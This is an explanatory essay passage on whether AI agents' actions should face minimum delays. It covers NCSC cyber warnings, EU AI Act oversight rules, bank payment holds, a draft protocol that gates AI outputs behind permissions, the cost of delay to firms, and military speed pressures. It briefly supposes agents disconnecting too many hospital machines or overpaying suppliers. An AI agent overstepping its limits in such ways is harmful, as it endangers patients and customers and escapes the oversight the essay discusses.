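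Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September 2026. The agency found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. It thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Much of that practice, such as removing forgotten keys and closing unused connections, happens before an attack and can wait a day for review. But a company that puts the work off for months gives persistent attackers more time to find the gaps.

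The time available for installing fixes is shrinking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations on 1 December to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the country's AI Security Institute had built. There are also many more fixes to install, too many for any company to study each one for a day. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC's chief executive says that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

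During an attack, it helps to have separate delay rules for containing the damage and for cleaning up afterward. An agent that sees a machine sending out customer records should be able to disconnect it in seconds. If the agent is wrong, someone can reconnect the machine, although its users lose service in the meantime. Wiping the machine can wait a day, because a disconnected machine can't spread the attack and the evidence on it may be useful. The agent can also block a suspicious login immediately but wait to delete the account. Any counterattack should certainly wait, since the computers used in the attack may belong to an innocent company that was also broken into.

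Even containment can go badly wrong when an agent applies it too widely. Disconnecting one hospital computer is a nuisance, but disconnecting all of them could endanger patients. A sensible limit would let the agent isolate a few machines immediately and require a person's approval to isolate more.

According to Futurescot, the NCSC wants agents to spot weaknesses and contain breaches at machine speed in the future. But one of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers don't have to wait until the technology is that mature, because they lose little when an attempt fails. Like the firms in the bottom row of the earlier table, they bear almost none of the harm their mistakes cause.

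### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that employers use to choose staff and that lenders use to assess borrowers. The person overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it, for example with a stop button. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, but it sets no minimum time for the person to think.

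The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a delay in its rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This is staged commitment, because action depends on two people's agreement, which they could give within seconds.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 would apply in most cases from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Neither timetable would add a waiting period.

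For general-purpose models, the Act instead presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Osogami objects that this threshold is a poor guide to what agents can do, because much of their ability comes from computation after training. His proposed cap on an agent's consecutive steps would rise only after slightly shorter runs had proved safe. A competitive firm might accept this more readily than a fixed wait, since a good record would earn its agents more freedom. But a record of harmless runs is weak evidence about the risk of very rare catastrophes.

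Under UK payment rules, a bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, it may take up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer and it needs the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

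The bank may hold the payment for up to four days, but can release it as soon as it is satisfied. Making the bank pay for the delay discourages it from holding payments carelessly. The rule also does not slow the great majority of payments, because they arouse no suspicion. An agent's mistaken payment might not arouse suspicion either, especially if the agent pays a familiar supplier ten times too much.

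Singapore went further in January 2022, when its financial regulator and banking association announced that a new digital token, which a customer uses to approve transactions on a phone, would take at least 12 hours to become active. The delay stops a thief who has stolen a customer's login from setting up a token and emptying the account that night. Because the wait is a true minimum, an AI agent that tried to set up a token would face it too, which shows that a rule about an action can slow agents without mentioning AI.

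In the draft technical standards *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*, Das (2026) proposes treating every consequential output from an AI system as a "candidate act" that has no effect until a protected program releases a single-use permission. The program first checks the output's sources, its likely consequences and the current state of the system. The receiving service, such as a bank, checks the permission before acting. As in *Faramesh*, an old approval is not enough if conditions have since changed.

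Besides allowing or refusing an act, the checking program can delay it, make it reversible, reduce its scope or try it on a small scale first. Das does not say how long the delay should last. The document is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards and has not endorsed the draft. The draft is tied to patent applications and expires in March 2027 unless someone replaces it.

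None of these rules and proposals sets a minimum delay specifically for AI agents. They are a small sample of the world's laws, so such a rule may exist elsewhere.

### What delay costs users and firms

Some of the best measurements of how much delay users will tolerate come from much shorter delays. Google slowed its search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds for some users, and the engineer Jake Brutlag reported in 2009 that they made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches a day. Even a 0.2% drop is a real loss for a company with billions of searches a day. The longer users experienced the delay, the more their searches fell, and after the longer delays the effect persisted for a while after normal speed returned.

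But people usually watch the screen while they wait for search results, and they often do something else after giving an agent a task. Google's findings on search delays are therefore a reason for caution about delaying every step, but a poor guide to what happens when one payment arrives a day late.

The economists Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the value of speed when firms race for the same trade. On the London Stock Exchange, they found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of all trading. The economists estimated that ending these races would lower investors' trading costs by 17%.

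Each trading firm gains by being slightly faster, but most of that gain comes at the expense of other traders. A fast firm that slowed down alone would lose races to its rivals. If all firms slowed down equally, investors would save money. A delay can therefore cost a firm much more than it costs society, and when a company reports the cost of a delay, it usually reports only its own.

### The military case for speed

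The argument against waiting is strongest in war, because the slower side can lose far more than it would in business. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile. If its software waits for a sailor to study the target, the missile will strike first.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, argued in 2021 that people could not defend against AI-enabled attacks without AI of their own. It opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. In effect, the commission feared that the United States would wait while its rivals acted.

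The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but sets no minimum time for that judgment. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need.

Acting quickly can also get a country's own forces killed. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq mistook a British and an American aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three crew members. Because the victims were on their own side, American commanders had a strong reason to slow down. The pressure to be careful is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians.

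Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", in which opposing systems might respond to each other so quickly that a small mistake turns into a battle before any commander understands what is happening. He points out that stock exchanges can halt trading after a flash crash, but no outside authority can pause fighting between two armies. The danger exists even if each system works as designed, so better testing by one side would not remove it.

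### Making it cheaper to wait

Advocates of delay can accept much of this and reply that few actions need to be delayed. In the game between the two firms, holding every offer costs the slower firm $4 million in lost business. Suppose it holds only its irreversible actions, and these make up 0.8% of the total, Anthropic's estimate for its customers' tool calls. If the value of speed is spread evenly over all actions, the loss falls to $32,000. If those few actions also cause nearly all the expensive mistakes, holding them saves the firm close to $2 million, so it should hold them whatever its rival does.

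Hard-to-reverse actions probably account for a disproportionate share of the value of speed, because signing a contract is hard to reverse and is also when the firm wins the business. The firm should still delay these actions as long as they account for less than half of the $4 million. The same reasoning suggests exempting a ship's defence against incoming missiles but requiring a pause before a strike on a building that will still be there in an hour.

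A service provider can also apply the delay to all its customers. If both firms must use a platform that holds every offer for an hour, neither can skip the wait, and both earn $10 million. As with Railway's undo window, no customer has to trust a rival to wait.

But providers compete with one another. The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that the fastest traders can't profit from prices that are about to change. It has operated as a full exchange since 2016 but handles only a few percent of US share trading, and its customers can easily send orders elsewhere. A delay by one provider works best where switching is difficult or where customers want the protection for themselves, such as protection against deleted databases. For payments, a regulator may have to require every bank to impose a delay.

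If no provider or regulator can make the rivals wait, they have to agree among themselves to do so. In the game, a firm that breaks such an agreement earns an extra $2 million in the first round. If its rival notices and stops waiting too, both earn $8 million instead of $10 million in every later round. The cheater's gain is gone after one such round, and it loses another $2 million in each round after that. The agreement can therefore last if the firms expect to meet many times and notice cheating quickly. Neither condition holds in a single decisive contest, such as a surprise attack.

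In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set no minimum time for that decision and no way to verify that either country keeps the promise. Each country still has a strong reason to keep it, because a mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation. Agreements on drones or cyberattacks will be harder to reach, because the side that makes a mistake with those can often leave others to suffer the consequences.
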